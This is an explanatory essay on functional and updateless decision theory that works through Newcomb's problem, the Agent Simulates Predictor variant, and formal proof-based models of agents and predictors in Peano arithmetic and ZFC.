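# Functional decision theory and the Agent Simulates Predictor problem

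## What does functional decision theory say about Newcomb's problem?

Under functional decision theory (FDT), a rational agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function that its decision computes, wherever that function matters. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory. Much of their case relies on Newcomb's problem, in which somebody has already predicted the agent's choice and agents that follow FDT tend to win a lot of money. But in a variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent can compute exactly what the predictor did, formal agents built on the same ideas win very little.

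### The problem and the two standard answers

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent stands in front of a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. A predictor with an excellent record has already studied the agent and gone away. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone, and otherwise she left it empty. The agent may now take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Dollars stand for whatever the agent cares about, and there are four possible payoffs:

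| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best effects. The agent's choice can't change what is in the opaque box. If p is the probability that this box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so she leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent typically gets $1,000.

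Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should pick the act that would be the best news. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Learning that one has one-boxed makes it 99% likely that the box is full, for an expected payoff of $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000, but their own probabilities give $990,000.) Learning that one has two-boxed makes it 99% likely that the box is empty, and the expected payoff drops to $11,000, so the EDT agent one-boxes. However, an agent already certain that it will two-box cannot make this comparison, because it gives one-boxing probability zero, which leaves probabilities conditional on one-boxing undefined. This exception matters a good deal once agents can prove theorems about themselves.

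*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) gives a blackmail case as a reason to look for a third theory, even though EDT already gets the million. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for accuracy and honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to her if and only if one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying would be proof that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays, although paying does nothing about termites. Agents that follow CDT or FDT refuse.

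So FDT needs a notion of dependence under which the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on the choice, but the termites do not depend on the payment. It can't use causation, because the choice does not cause the prediction, or correlation, because the termites are correlated with the payment.

### The rule

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation they want *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function, so both would behave differently if its output were different. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but it would be odd to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, that is mere correlation, because the one in Tokyo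 would still be pink if somebody had bought a green one in Paris. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, what a scribe writes down while watching a calculator also depends on the sum.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent plays the part of one calculator and the predictor's model of the agent plays the other. The rule for choosing is then

```
FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]
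```

where P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, a ranges over the available actions and V is the value of the outcome. The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To evaluate do(X = a), one sets the variable X to a, recomputes everything downstream of X in the graph, and leaves the rest alone. In words: for each action, suppose that this very procedure outputs that action, work out the expected payoff, and output the action that scores highest.

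The equation is not circular, even though the name FDT appears on both sides, because an agent can include a variable in its model before knowing the variable's value. FDT on the right is such a variable, standing for the procedure's output, and FDT on the left is the output itself.

CDT fits the same template except for what the agent intervenes on. Soares and Levinstein summarize FDT's approach as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." A CDT agent intervenes on its physical act. The prediction doesn't depend on that act, so it stays fixed. An FDT agent intervenes on the function, and both the act and the prediction depend on it.

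With a 99% accurate predictor the sums run as follows.

- If the function outputs one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. The expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- If the function outputs two-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.01. The expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000.

The FDT agent therefore one-boxes. FDT gives the same expected values as EDT, though it calculates them differently. One-boxing has the higher expected value even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If she is equally good at spotting one-boxers and two-boxers, her accuracy only has to exceed 50.05%.

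A common objection is that an agent who has followed this reasoning is almost sure that it will one-box, and hence that the opaque box is full, so it might as well take both boxes at the last moment and collect $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent weighs its options by what would hold if its decision procedure had a different output, not by what it believes about the box. If the procedure led to two-boxing on these inputs, the predictor's model of it very probably would too, and the box would be empty. This requires no signal traveling back in time. The agent declines to imagine its choice changing while an accurate prediction of that choice stays the same, so the reply depends heavily on the predictor being accurate.

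### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation needs an arrow in the graph from the agent's function to the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares supply it by assuming that the predictor holds an accurate representation of the agent's decision function, so that the agent in effect has a twin inside the predictor's mind. The representation might be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. It might also be imperfect, which they say weakens the dependence without removing it. Soares and Levinstein similarly require the predictor to run an algorithm very highly correlated with the agent's. They add that FDT needs an account of when two distinct algorithms are similar enough to vary together, and that nobody has a full one.

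The assumption is easy to apply in extreme cases. A predictor who runs an exact copy of the agent has the right kind of model, but one who looks up the agent's birthplace because she has noticed that Scots tend to one-box does not. Her prediction doesn't depend on the agent's function, so an FDT agent would take both boxes. Between these extremes are predictors who reason about the agent in general terms and reach a correct conclusion without going through the agent's own steps. Agent Simulates Predictor has a predictor of this kind, and the definition of subjunctive dependence (two systems computing the same function) does not clearly cover her.

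FDT also has a deeper gap, because it asks the agent to evaluate *logical counterfactuals*, which are claims about what would be the case if a computation gave an output that it does not in fact give. An ordinary counterfactual, such as "if it had rained, they would have cancelled the match", describes a way the world could have gone. But if a procedure outputs one-boxing on a given input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. Textbook logic doesn't help, because it counts a conditional with a false "if" part as true whatever comes after. Both "if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, I would be rich" and "if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, I would be poor" are therefore true, whereas an agent comparing its options needs one such claim to be true and the other false.

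Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of this. They would have liked an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the agent's picture of a world where the sentence is true, but it isn't clear how to define one, so they require the graph G as an input instead. CDT needs a graph too, but Pearl explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, and no comparable method exists for the logical arrows. They call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory".

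They argue that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though its falsity may well be a contradiction. This is a fair point, but those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. It is much less clear what an agent should imagine once it has finished the computation and knows the result.

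Soares has a better argument in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent. He says any deterministic agent that compares several actions must imagine impossibilities, since it will only ever take one of them. Even a CDT agent facing a perfect predictor imagines the predictor getting it wrong. That seems right, so one cannot dismiss FDT just for imagining impossibilities. But the argument does not settle which impossibilities to imagine, and Soares grants in the same exchange that he and his colleagues know how to respect logical dependencies in many simple cases but not in general. Newcomb's problem is one of the simple cases, where whoever describes the problem can draw the graph by hand. The right graphs for other cases are still disputed.

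### Updateless decision theory

Most of the formal results on Agent Simulates Predictor concern updateless decision theory (UDT), an older theory closely related to FDT. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* traces UDT to a post that Wei Dai published on the forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009, before the theory had its name. An updateless agent picks a *policy*, a complete mapping from possible observations to actions, and judges policies by its prior beliefs, the ones it held before observing anything.

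McAllister (2011) writes this out as an algorithm in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Before looking at any input, the agent computes the expected utility of implementing each possible mapping f from inputs to outputs. To do this, it weights the utility of each possible outcome by how strongly f favours it and adds up the results. It keeps the best mapping, f\*, and when an input X arrives, it returns f\*(X). The agent's output can therefore depend on the input, but the agent never uses the input to re-score the mappings.

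This matters in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the larger one only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that first updates on seeing a full box will take both, since $1,001,000 beats $1,000,000. An updateless agent compares the policies' expected values before the observation. With 99% accuracy, the policy "leave the $1,000 if the box is full, take both if it is empty" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while "take both whatever I see" is worth $11,000. So the updateless agent leaves the $1,000 even when it sees that the larger box is full. FDT gives the same answer, and Yudkowsky and Soares defend it at length.

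Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalization of UDT and the successor to timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's. When MIRI announced their paper, it wrote that timeless decision theory "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". FDT and UDT are closer than the formula above suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also picks policies, and that they wrote the rule in terms of single actions only because the difference doesn't matter for the problems in their paper. Abram Demski, who has worked on these theories for years, understands FDT as an umbrella term for the decision theories developed around MIRI. He considers it vague partly by design, and UDT the more concrete illustration.

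Nobody can run FDT without a theory of logical counterfactuals. Adding a definite way to evaluate these counterfactuals, such as formal proof, gives a program whose behaviour can be proved. This is why people take results about UDT-style programs to bear on FDT. But when such a program fails, the fault may lie with FDT or with the method used to evaluate counterfactuals. The failure counts against FDT only to the extent that other methods would fail too.

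### Agents as programs

In the usual formal setting the whole world is a computer program, U(), which takes no input and returns the agent's payoff. The agent is a subprogram, A(), somewhere inside it. With 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0   # the prediction
    if A() == 1:                          # the choice
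        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

U() calls A() once to fill the box and once to find out what the agent does. The agent has the source code of both programs, including its own, which is possible because a standard trick called quining lets a program contain a full copy of its own text. U() takes no input, so its value is a constant, but the agent can still try to maximise it because it does not yet know what the constant is. If it can prove that returning 1 implies a higher payoff than returning 2, it has a reason to return 1. An agent that searches for proofs of the form "if I do this, I get that much" and acts on the best one it finds is called a proof-based agent. Understanding the mathematical results about such agents requires a few notions from logic.

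A *formal proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof, and can also list all possible proofs one after another. *Peano arithmetic* (PA) is a set of axioms for the counting numbers. Two of them govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) is the number after y. These are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, since S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)). Numbers can encode programs, so PA can also express statements like "A() returns 1". Whenever an ordinary program stops with some output, PA has a proof that it does, which retraces the run step by step.

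A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. PA with the added axiom 0 = 1 is inconsistent, because PA already proves that 0 ≠ 1, and every statement follows from a contradiction. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. If PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a system that is still consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but unsound, because the new axiom is false.

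*ZFC* is standard set theory, a system strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. It is stronger than PA. For example, ZFC proves that PA never proves 0 = 1, which PA cannot prove about itself if it is consistent. ZFC also proves that everything PA proves about numbers is true. Someone who reasons in ZFC can therefore vouch for every conclusion of someone who reasons in PA, but not vice versa.

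A *halting oracle* is an imagined device that instantly determines whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no ordinary program can do this in every case. Consider a program that runs through the even numbers above 2 and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it stops, and the oracle's answer would settle Goldbach's conjecture. The oracle can also determine whether a statement has a proof in PA, if it is given a program that goes through all PA proofs and stops when it finds a proof of that statement.

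*A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a post by the LessWrong contributor cousin_it that develops an idea worked out with Vladimir Nesov, puts these pieces together. The trouble it deals with is the one about conditionals with false "if" parts. Suppose that a proof-based agent came upon a proof that A() = 2. It would then also have a proof of "A() = 1 implies U() = 0", because anything at all follows from the false supposition that A() = 1. One-boxing would look worthless, the agent would return 2, and the silly proof would have made itself correct. To prevent this, the agent in the post goes through three steps:

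1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once. (The post calls this playing chicken with the universe.)
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u".
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

The oracle makes it possible to check proofs of any length in the first two steps. In Newcomb's problem, PA proves that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000. Both follow from the code of U(), without looking inside A(). If PA is sound, it cannot also prove a different value for one-boxing, such as that A() = 1 implies U() = 42. The two values would contradict each other, so PA would prove that A() ≠ 1. The agent would then return 1 in its first step, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes.

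The post originally used "inconsistent" where it now uses "unsound", and the word was changed after a reader objected. If PA proves that A() ≠ 1 but the agent returns 1, PA has proved something false, which makes it unsound. It is inconsistent only if it also proves that A() = 1. PA would prove this for an ordinary program by retracing the run, but it cannot in general do so for this agent, because the agent consults an oracle.

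This analysis depends on the line of U() that fills the opaque box. In that line, the predictor calls A(), which is the strongest form of the assumption that the predictor has an accurate model of the agent. This call is why we can read the payoff of each action from the code. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the box's contents depend instead on a separate program that reasons about A() without running it and is simple enough for A() to run.

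## What is the Agent Simulates Predictor problem?

Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) has the same boxes and payoffs as Newcomb's problem, but the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely. The predictor knows which decision theory the agent runs and how much computing power it has, and she works out what it will do from these facts, without simulating it in any detail. The agent runs UDT and can find out what she predicted before it chooses. Under these conditions it takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the agent gets $1,000.

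### Where the problem came from

Gary Drescher proposed the problem in April 2010 on a private mailing list called the decision theory workshop, where a small group was developing UDT and related theories. Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it) posted it on LessWrong in 2011 with Drescher's permission. In the discussion that followed, Drescher gave some of the credit to Wei Dai and others, who had already found a similar problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

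One of those earlier scenarios appears in Wei Dai's *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a collection of his old mailing-list messages. Two players who both run UDT play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, each choosing whether to cooperate or defect without seeing what the other does. Suppose each gets $5 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets $6 and the other gets nothing. Player A has to decide within 10^100 steps of computation, player B is allowed vastly more, and both know this.

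Two agents running the same theory should cooperate, since each can reason that the other's choice will match its own, and both get $5 if they cooperate but only $1 if they defect. But as B works out what would follow from each choice, it will probably prove what A does by simulating A. Once B knows A's move, it defects, because defecting earns it $1 more whichever move A makes. If A can foresee this, it has no reason to cooperate either, and they get $1 each. B ends up worse off because it happened to simulate A, though it never set out to exploit A. Wei Dai called this the "unintentional simulation" problem.

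Drescher replaced A with a predictor. Filling the opaque box replaces cooperating, and the $1,000 replaces the extra dollar. A predictor only tries to predict correctly, so only one decision is left to judge.

Wei Dai used the same trick in April 2010 to construct two more problems that he thought UDT would handle badly. In one, the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10^100 steps, and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has one-boxed by then. The agent has 10^200 steps, but if it uses more than 10^100 of them, the opaque box is empty even if it eventually one-boxes. In the other, the agent picks one of a million boxes. The predictor has already used 10^100 steps, and any shortcuts she could find, to guess which box it will pick, and has put $1 million in every other box. The agent gets slightly more time than she had, but not her source code, and it does best if its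 choice is hard to guess.

Wei Dai wasn't sure whether UDT fails on these problems for the same reason as on Drescher's. But he concluded more generally that the world may respond to many properties of a decision computation besides its final output, such as how long it takes or how predictable it is. This is a problem for FDT too, because it ranks actions by supposing that one fixed procedure gives different outputs.

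FDT appeared only in 2017, so its defenders inherited Drescher's problem along with the older theory. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page now lists eight posts by seven contributors, including formal models, attempted repairs and a post on whether the problem is fair.

### The argument step by step

UDT normally handles predictors well. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes an AI deciding whether to give a predictor $100 after a coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have rewarded the AI if she expected it to pay. The AI's model of the world contains the predictor's program, which the AI examines to judge its accuracy. The AI should pay if outputting "give $100" makes the program sufficiently more likely to predict "give $100".

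This works as long as the AI is unsure what the predictor's program will return. But in ASP the agent can find out by running the program to the end. Drescher then argues as follows.

1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether she predicted one-boxing or two-boxing.
2. It gives that prediction probability 1, and the probability stays at 1 whichever action the agent considers.
3. If the opaque box holds X dollars, one-boxing pays X and two-boxing pays X + 1,000. So the agent two-boxes, whether X is 0 or 1,000,000.
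4. The predictor knows that the agent runs UDT and will simulate her. She can go through steps 1 to 3 herself, because they don't depend on the value of X. She concludes that the agent will two-box and leaves the opaque box empty.
5. The agent's simulation correctly shows that she predicted two-boxing. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Step 2 follows from the definition of conditional probability:

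```
P(full | one-boxing) = P(full and one-boxing) / P(one-boxing)
```

If the agent is certain that the box is full, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the answer is 1. If it is certain that the box is empty, the top is 0 and so is the answer. The same goes for two-boxing. (As with EDT, this assumes that the agent isn't already certain what it will do.)

The case for one-boxing in the ordinary problem was that a full box is much more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. In ASP the two probabilities are either both 1 or both 0, so the UDT agent makes the same calculation as a CDT agent.

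Being updateless doesn't prevent this, because the agent in ASP learns the prediction by calculation rather than observation. UDT requires the agent to ignore its observations when it compares policies, but allows it to use anything it can calculate.

Drescher's complaint is that the agent would do better with a different decision theory, provided that the theory doesn't two-box here and that the predictor can tell that it doesn't. An agent that knows the prediction can respond to it in four ways:

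| What the agent does | Which prediction would be correct | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes whatever she predicted | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Takes the opaque box alone whatever she predicted | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Does what she predicted | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Does the opposite of what she predicted | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

Drescher's agent takes both boxes whatever the predictor predicted. A crude program that always one-boxes is just as easy to predict but earns a thousand times as much money. An agent that did the opposite of the prediction would make accurate prediction impossible, but UDT gives Drescher's agent no reason to do that. The agent always calculates that two-boxing earns $1,000 more, so its choice is easy to predict.

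### Why computing power seems to hurt

The agent must have enough computing power to simulate the predictor, and the predictor must be able to predict the agent without running it. If each program had to run the other to reach its answer, neither would finish. If the agent couldn't simulate the predictor either, it would have to treat the prediction as uncertain, and it could one-box for the usual reasons. Slepnev pointed out that a human like him can win in this situation although UDT can't. A person can't simulate the predictor, so he can only reason that the predictor understands how he makes decisions.

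The predictor needs some general insight into the agent. You can know without running it that a program that doubles whole numbers will return an even number. Similarly, she can know that a UDT agent will two-box once it has worked out her prediction, whatever that prediction is. In the formal versions of the problem, she gets this insight from stronger axioms. Without this insight, she would be no better than the predictor who goes by birthplace, and the agent might as well take the extra $1,000.

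Under both conditions, the agent's extra computing power seems to be a handicap. When Wei Dai raised the Prisoner's Dilemma version in August 2009, Yudkowsky disagreed, answering that rational agents should never regret having more computing power, because they can always use less of it. He compared the stronger player's position to a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver is known to respond sensibly to whatever the other does, the other can win by throwing her steering wheel out of the window.

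Being able to work out what somebody else will do can help an agent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can compute the opponent's move wins every time. In Chicken and ASP, this ability hurts the agent because the other party acts on an expectation of how the agent will use what it knows. The loss comes from combining the ability to compute the prediction with a rule of always choosing the best response to it. An agent that had vast computing power but one-boxed regardless of the prediction would get the million.

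Yudkowsky's reply is right about what a powerful agent could do. But an agent only does what its theory recommends, so it gets the million only if its theory recommends holding back. Slepnev said that the formal versions of UDT available in 2011 failed on ASP because they had no concept of "stop thinking".

This is awkward for anyone who wants a theory of ideal agents. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) look for an ideal decision procedure that artificial systems could approximate. A system should do better as it gets closer to the ideal. But if the ideal is UDT with plenty of computing power, a system that is too weak to simulate the predictor could win the million, then fail to win it after an upgrade.

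### Does the problem contradict itself?

Some readers of Slepnev's post suspected that the problem makes no sense. One objected that the predictor seems to predict both correctly and incorrectly. Her prediction seems to respond to the agent when we work out what she does, because we assume that she foresees the agent's two-boxing. But it seems fixed when we work out what the agent does, because we assume that the simulated predictor behaves the same whatever the agent decides.

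But the predictor makes no mistake. She predicts two-boxing, the agent learns this by simulating her, and the agent two-boxes. These events are consistent with each other, and it is possible to write programs that provably behave this way.

The tension is in how the agent evaluates its options. Having found that the opaque box is empty, it compares $1,000 for two-boxing with $0 for one-boxing. It could get $0 only if the predictor had wrongly predicted two-boxing. If the agent had found the box full, it would have compared $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,001,000 for two-boxing, and it could get the larger amount only if the predictor had wrongly predicted one-boxing. In both cases, the agent compares a payoff that it can get from an accurate predictor with one that it can't. In the ordinary problem, FDT recommends one-boxing because it doesn't make this comparison.

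Another reader tried to remove the tension by arguing that the simulation should leave the prediction open while the agent is undecided. I think the natural reply from Drescher's side would be that this misreads the set-up, since the predictor doesn't wait for the agent to finish.

 She reaches her answer by a shortcut, so her program returns a definite result even while the agent is still deliberating.

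The agent has calculated the prediction correctly, and it normally makes sense to hold a known fact fixed while deciding what to do, so it would be too quick to call its reasoning a simple blunder. A settled prediction can still depend on the program being predicted, just as a calculator showing 7336 would have shown something else if somebody had typed in a different sum. If a one-boxing program had faced the boxes, the predictor would have filled the opaque one. That claim is straightforward because it concerns a different program. But the agent needs to know what would happen if its own program, unchanged, returned one-boxing. This is a logical counterfactual, and the agent evaluates it by holding the predictor's output fixed, even though the predictor reached that output by reasoning about the agent's program.

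## What do the formal models prove?

Drescher's argument is informal, and it gives the predictor an insight into the agent without explaining where she gets it. Formal models turn the agent and the predictor into programs that search for proofs, which makes it possible to prove what each will do. The world program differs from the one for Newcomb's problem in a single line:

```
opaque = 1000000 if Omega() == 1 else 0   # the prediction
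```

Omega is the usual name for the predictor in this literature. Omega() returns 1 if it predicts one-boxing and 2 if it predicts two-boxing. It makes this prediction by looking for a proof about what A() returns, without ever running A().

### Slepnev's model

Slepnev included a formal model when he posted the problem in 2011. His agent goes through every proof up to some length M and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor goes through every proof up to length N, which is much smaller than M. If she finds a proof of what the agent will do, she fills or empties the opaque box accordingly. She also has one axiom the agent lacks, stating that the agent's proof system is consistent.

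The gap between M and N has to be enormous. To prove what the predictor does, the agent needs a proof that retraces her whole search. If proofs are written in an alphabet of 50 symbols and N is only 100, she has about 10^170 strings to check, so M must be larger than that. The predictor has no hope of running the agent. But she can find a short proof of what it does:

1. Her own search is finite, so the opaque box will hold some definite amount X. The agent searches far enough to retrace her run and prove what X is.
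2. The agent therefore proves "A() = 1 implies U() = X" and "A() = 2 implies U() = X + 1,000".
3. Suppose that it one-boxes anyway. Then it must also have proved that one-boxing leads to some payoff of at least X + 1,000.
4. In that case its system assigns two different payoffs to one-boxing, so it proves that A() ≠ 1. But the system can also prove that A() = 1, by retracing the run in which the agent one-boxes. So the system is inconsistent.
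5. By the predictor's extra axiom, the system is consistent. So the agent two-boxes.

If N is large enough, the predictor finds this proof and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent retraces the predictor's run, proves that one-boxing leads to $0 and two-boxing to $1,000, and takes both boxes.

The predictor finds a proof even when the agent simulates her, because the five steps don't require her to run the agent or to know X. One reader thought she was bound to find no proof either way in this case, and objected that the model doesn't specify what she does then.

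Step 4 uses a feature of proof-based agents that Slepnev had described in an earlier post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. Most of the theorems such an agent proves start from a false supposition, but the supposition behind the theorem it acts on has to be true, because the agent makes it true by acting. The agent also cannot derive a contradiction from its false suppositions. Otherwise it could "prove" that some action leads to an arbitrarily high payoff, and it would take that action, which would show that its axioms were inconsistent. The earlier post treated this as a reason to trust the agent's reasoning, but in ASP it also makes the agent predictable to anybody who assumes that its axioms are consistent.

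Another reader thought that the extra axiom gave the predictor an unfair advantage, since the agent can't have a matching axiom about her. If the agent's system S and the predictor's system T each had an axiom that the other was consistent, both would be inconsistent. S could prove its own consistency by contradiction. If S were inconsistent, there would be a proof of a contradiction in S. T could check this proof, so T would prove that S is inconsistent. But T also has the axiom that S is consistent, so T would be inconsistent, which contradicts S's axiom about T. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so S is inconsistent. The same argument works for T.

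### LaVictoire's lemma

In 2015 Patrick LaVictoire, who posts on LessWrong as orthonormal, compared two cases, one where a proof-based agent wins and one where it loses. He hadn't noticed that the losing case closely resembled Slepnev's model. When Slepnev pointed this out, LaVictoire admitted that he had skipped the second half of the post he was quoting.

In both cases, one party reasons in ZFC but only searches proofs up to length N, while the other reasons in PA, which has weaker axioms, but can search proofs of any length. Each can therefore predict the other. The PA party can retrace everything the ZFC party does. The ZFC party can't retrace the PA party's longer search, but it can prove that the PA party's conclusions are true.

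The second kind of prediction depends on a lemma. Let A() be a program that returns either 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that A() stops within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

```
A() = 1  if and only if  PA proves "A() = 1"
```

"Short" here means a length of roughly log N, which grows like the number of digits in N. There are two directions to prove.

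- **If PA proves that A() = 1, then A() = 1.** This holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound.
- **If A() = 1, then PA proves that A() = 1.** The program stops after a limited number of steps, and PA can retrace them one by one. ZFC doesn't have to write out this long proof. It only has to prove that there is one, which takes far fewer symbols.

The same reasoning works for A() = 2.

PA can't in general prove the first direction about itself. Suppose the program returns 2. PA can prove this by retracing the run. If PA could also prove the first direction, it could prove that it never proves A() = 1. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so PA would have proved its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. So someone reasoning in PA can find out what the program returns by following the run, but can't assume in advance that whatever PA proves about the program is true.

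LaVictoire underestimated the length of PA's proof. He allowed a constant times N steps for retracing the run, but a commenter pointed out that the number of symbols matters more, because it determines how long it takes to check a proof or find one by exhaustive search. The obvious proof describes the contents of the machine's memory after every tick. After t ticks there may be t symbols to write down, so a run of N ticks needs about 1 + 2 + … + N symbols, or roughly N²/2. For a million ticks, that is about 500 billion symbols. The commenter wasn't sure of the true figure, but expected it to be at most some fixed power of N.

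This doesn't affect LaVictoire's conclusions. The lemma only requires that PA has a proof of some length, and in both of his cases the party that searches PA has no length limit. The correction would matter if both parties had limits and somebody had to work out how far apart to set them.

### Case 1: the agent trusts the predictor

In the first case, the predictor searches the proofs in PA until she finds one that the agent one-boxes or one that it two-boxes. She fills the opaque box if the proof shows that the agent one-boxes, and empties it if the proof shows that the agent two-boxes or if there is no proof of either.

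The agent searches the ZFC proofs of length up to N several times. It looks first for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. As soon as it finds a proof, it takes the action that the proof is about. If it finds none, it two-boxes.

The lemma lets the agent prove that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000. If the agent one-boxes, PA proves that it does and, being sound, doesn't also prove that it two-boxes. The predictor therefore finds the right proof and fills the box, which gives the first theorem. The second follows by the same reasoning. Both proofs are short, so they fit within the limit if N is large enough.

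1. *$1,001,000.* Suppose that the agent found a proof that two-boxing leads to this amount. ZFC also proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000, so ZFC would prove that the agent doesn't two-box. But the agent would act on the proof it had found and two-box, and ZFC could prove this by retracing the run. ZFC would then be inconsistent. A proof that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000 would cause the same trouble. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds nothing.
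2. *$1,000,000.* The agent can't find a proof that two-boxing leads to this amount, for the same reason. But it does find the proof that one-boxing does, so it one-boxes.

The agent stops after a finite number of steps, before it looks for $1,000, so PA proves that it one-boxes. The predictor eventually finds a proof of this and fills the box, so the agent gets $1,000,000.

The agent wins by using a general theorem that the predictor's prediction will match its choice, whatever that choice is, which is how FDT is supposed to reason in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. It never learns the prediction by simulating the predictor, because she may have to search until she reaches a proof that retraces the agent's entire run, and the agent couldn't simulate a search that long.

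LaVictoire, reasoning from outside the problem, also assumes that ZFC is consistent when he proves that the agent wins. The agent can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so it can't rule out in advance that it will find a proof of a $1,001,000 payoff. It searches for one and doesn't find it.

### Case 2: the agent simulates the predictor

LaVictoire then swaps the two kinds of reasoning. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches all PA proofs, still starting with $1,001,000 and working down. If there is no proof that an action leads to $1,001,000, an ordinary program would search forever and never reach the next amount, so the agent has a halting oracle.

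This time the lemma applies to the predictor's program, because only her program has a limited run. ZFC proves that Omega() = 1 if and only if PA proves that Omega() = 1, and likewise for Omega() = 2. She can then reason about both possible predictions without knowing which one she will make.

Suppose the predictor predicts one-boxing. PA can verify her computation, so it proves that the opaque box is full and hence that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. The agent looks for that amount first, so it finds a proof and takes both boxes. It would one-box instead if it first found a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000. But PA also proves that one-boxing with a full box leads to $1,000,000, so it would then prove that the agent doesn't one-box, which would be false. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so the predictor can rule this out.

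If she predicts two-boxing, PA proves that the box is empty, that one-boxing leads to $0 and that two-boxing leads to $1,000. The agent looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, and then for one that some action leads to $1,000,000. It finds neither, since acting on such a proof would again make PA unsound. It then finds the proof that two-boxing leads to $1,000 and takes both boxes.

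The agent two-boxes in either case. The predictor proves this in ZFC quickly enough to stay within her limit, so she leaves the opaque box empty. The agent then finds that one-boxing would get it nothing, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Both agents search for the highest payoff in the same way, so the result can't be explained by a preference for two-boxing in the second agent. In Case 1, the agent can prove that the prediction will match its choice. In Case 2, the agent can't prove this, but it can prove what the prediction is, which makes the prediction look independent of its choice.

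A commenter pointed out that the agent's system in this case doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, and if ZFC were inconsistent, the predictor could have "proved" anything. The same caveat applies to Slepnev's model. The commenter thought one could argue that two-boxing is right for an agent in this position. Whether it is depends on what the agent should imagine when it considers one-boxing.

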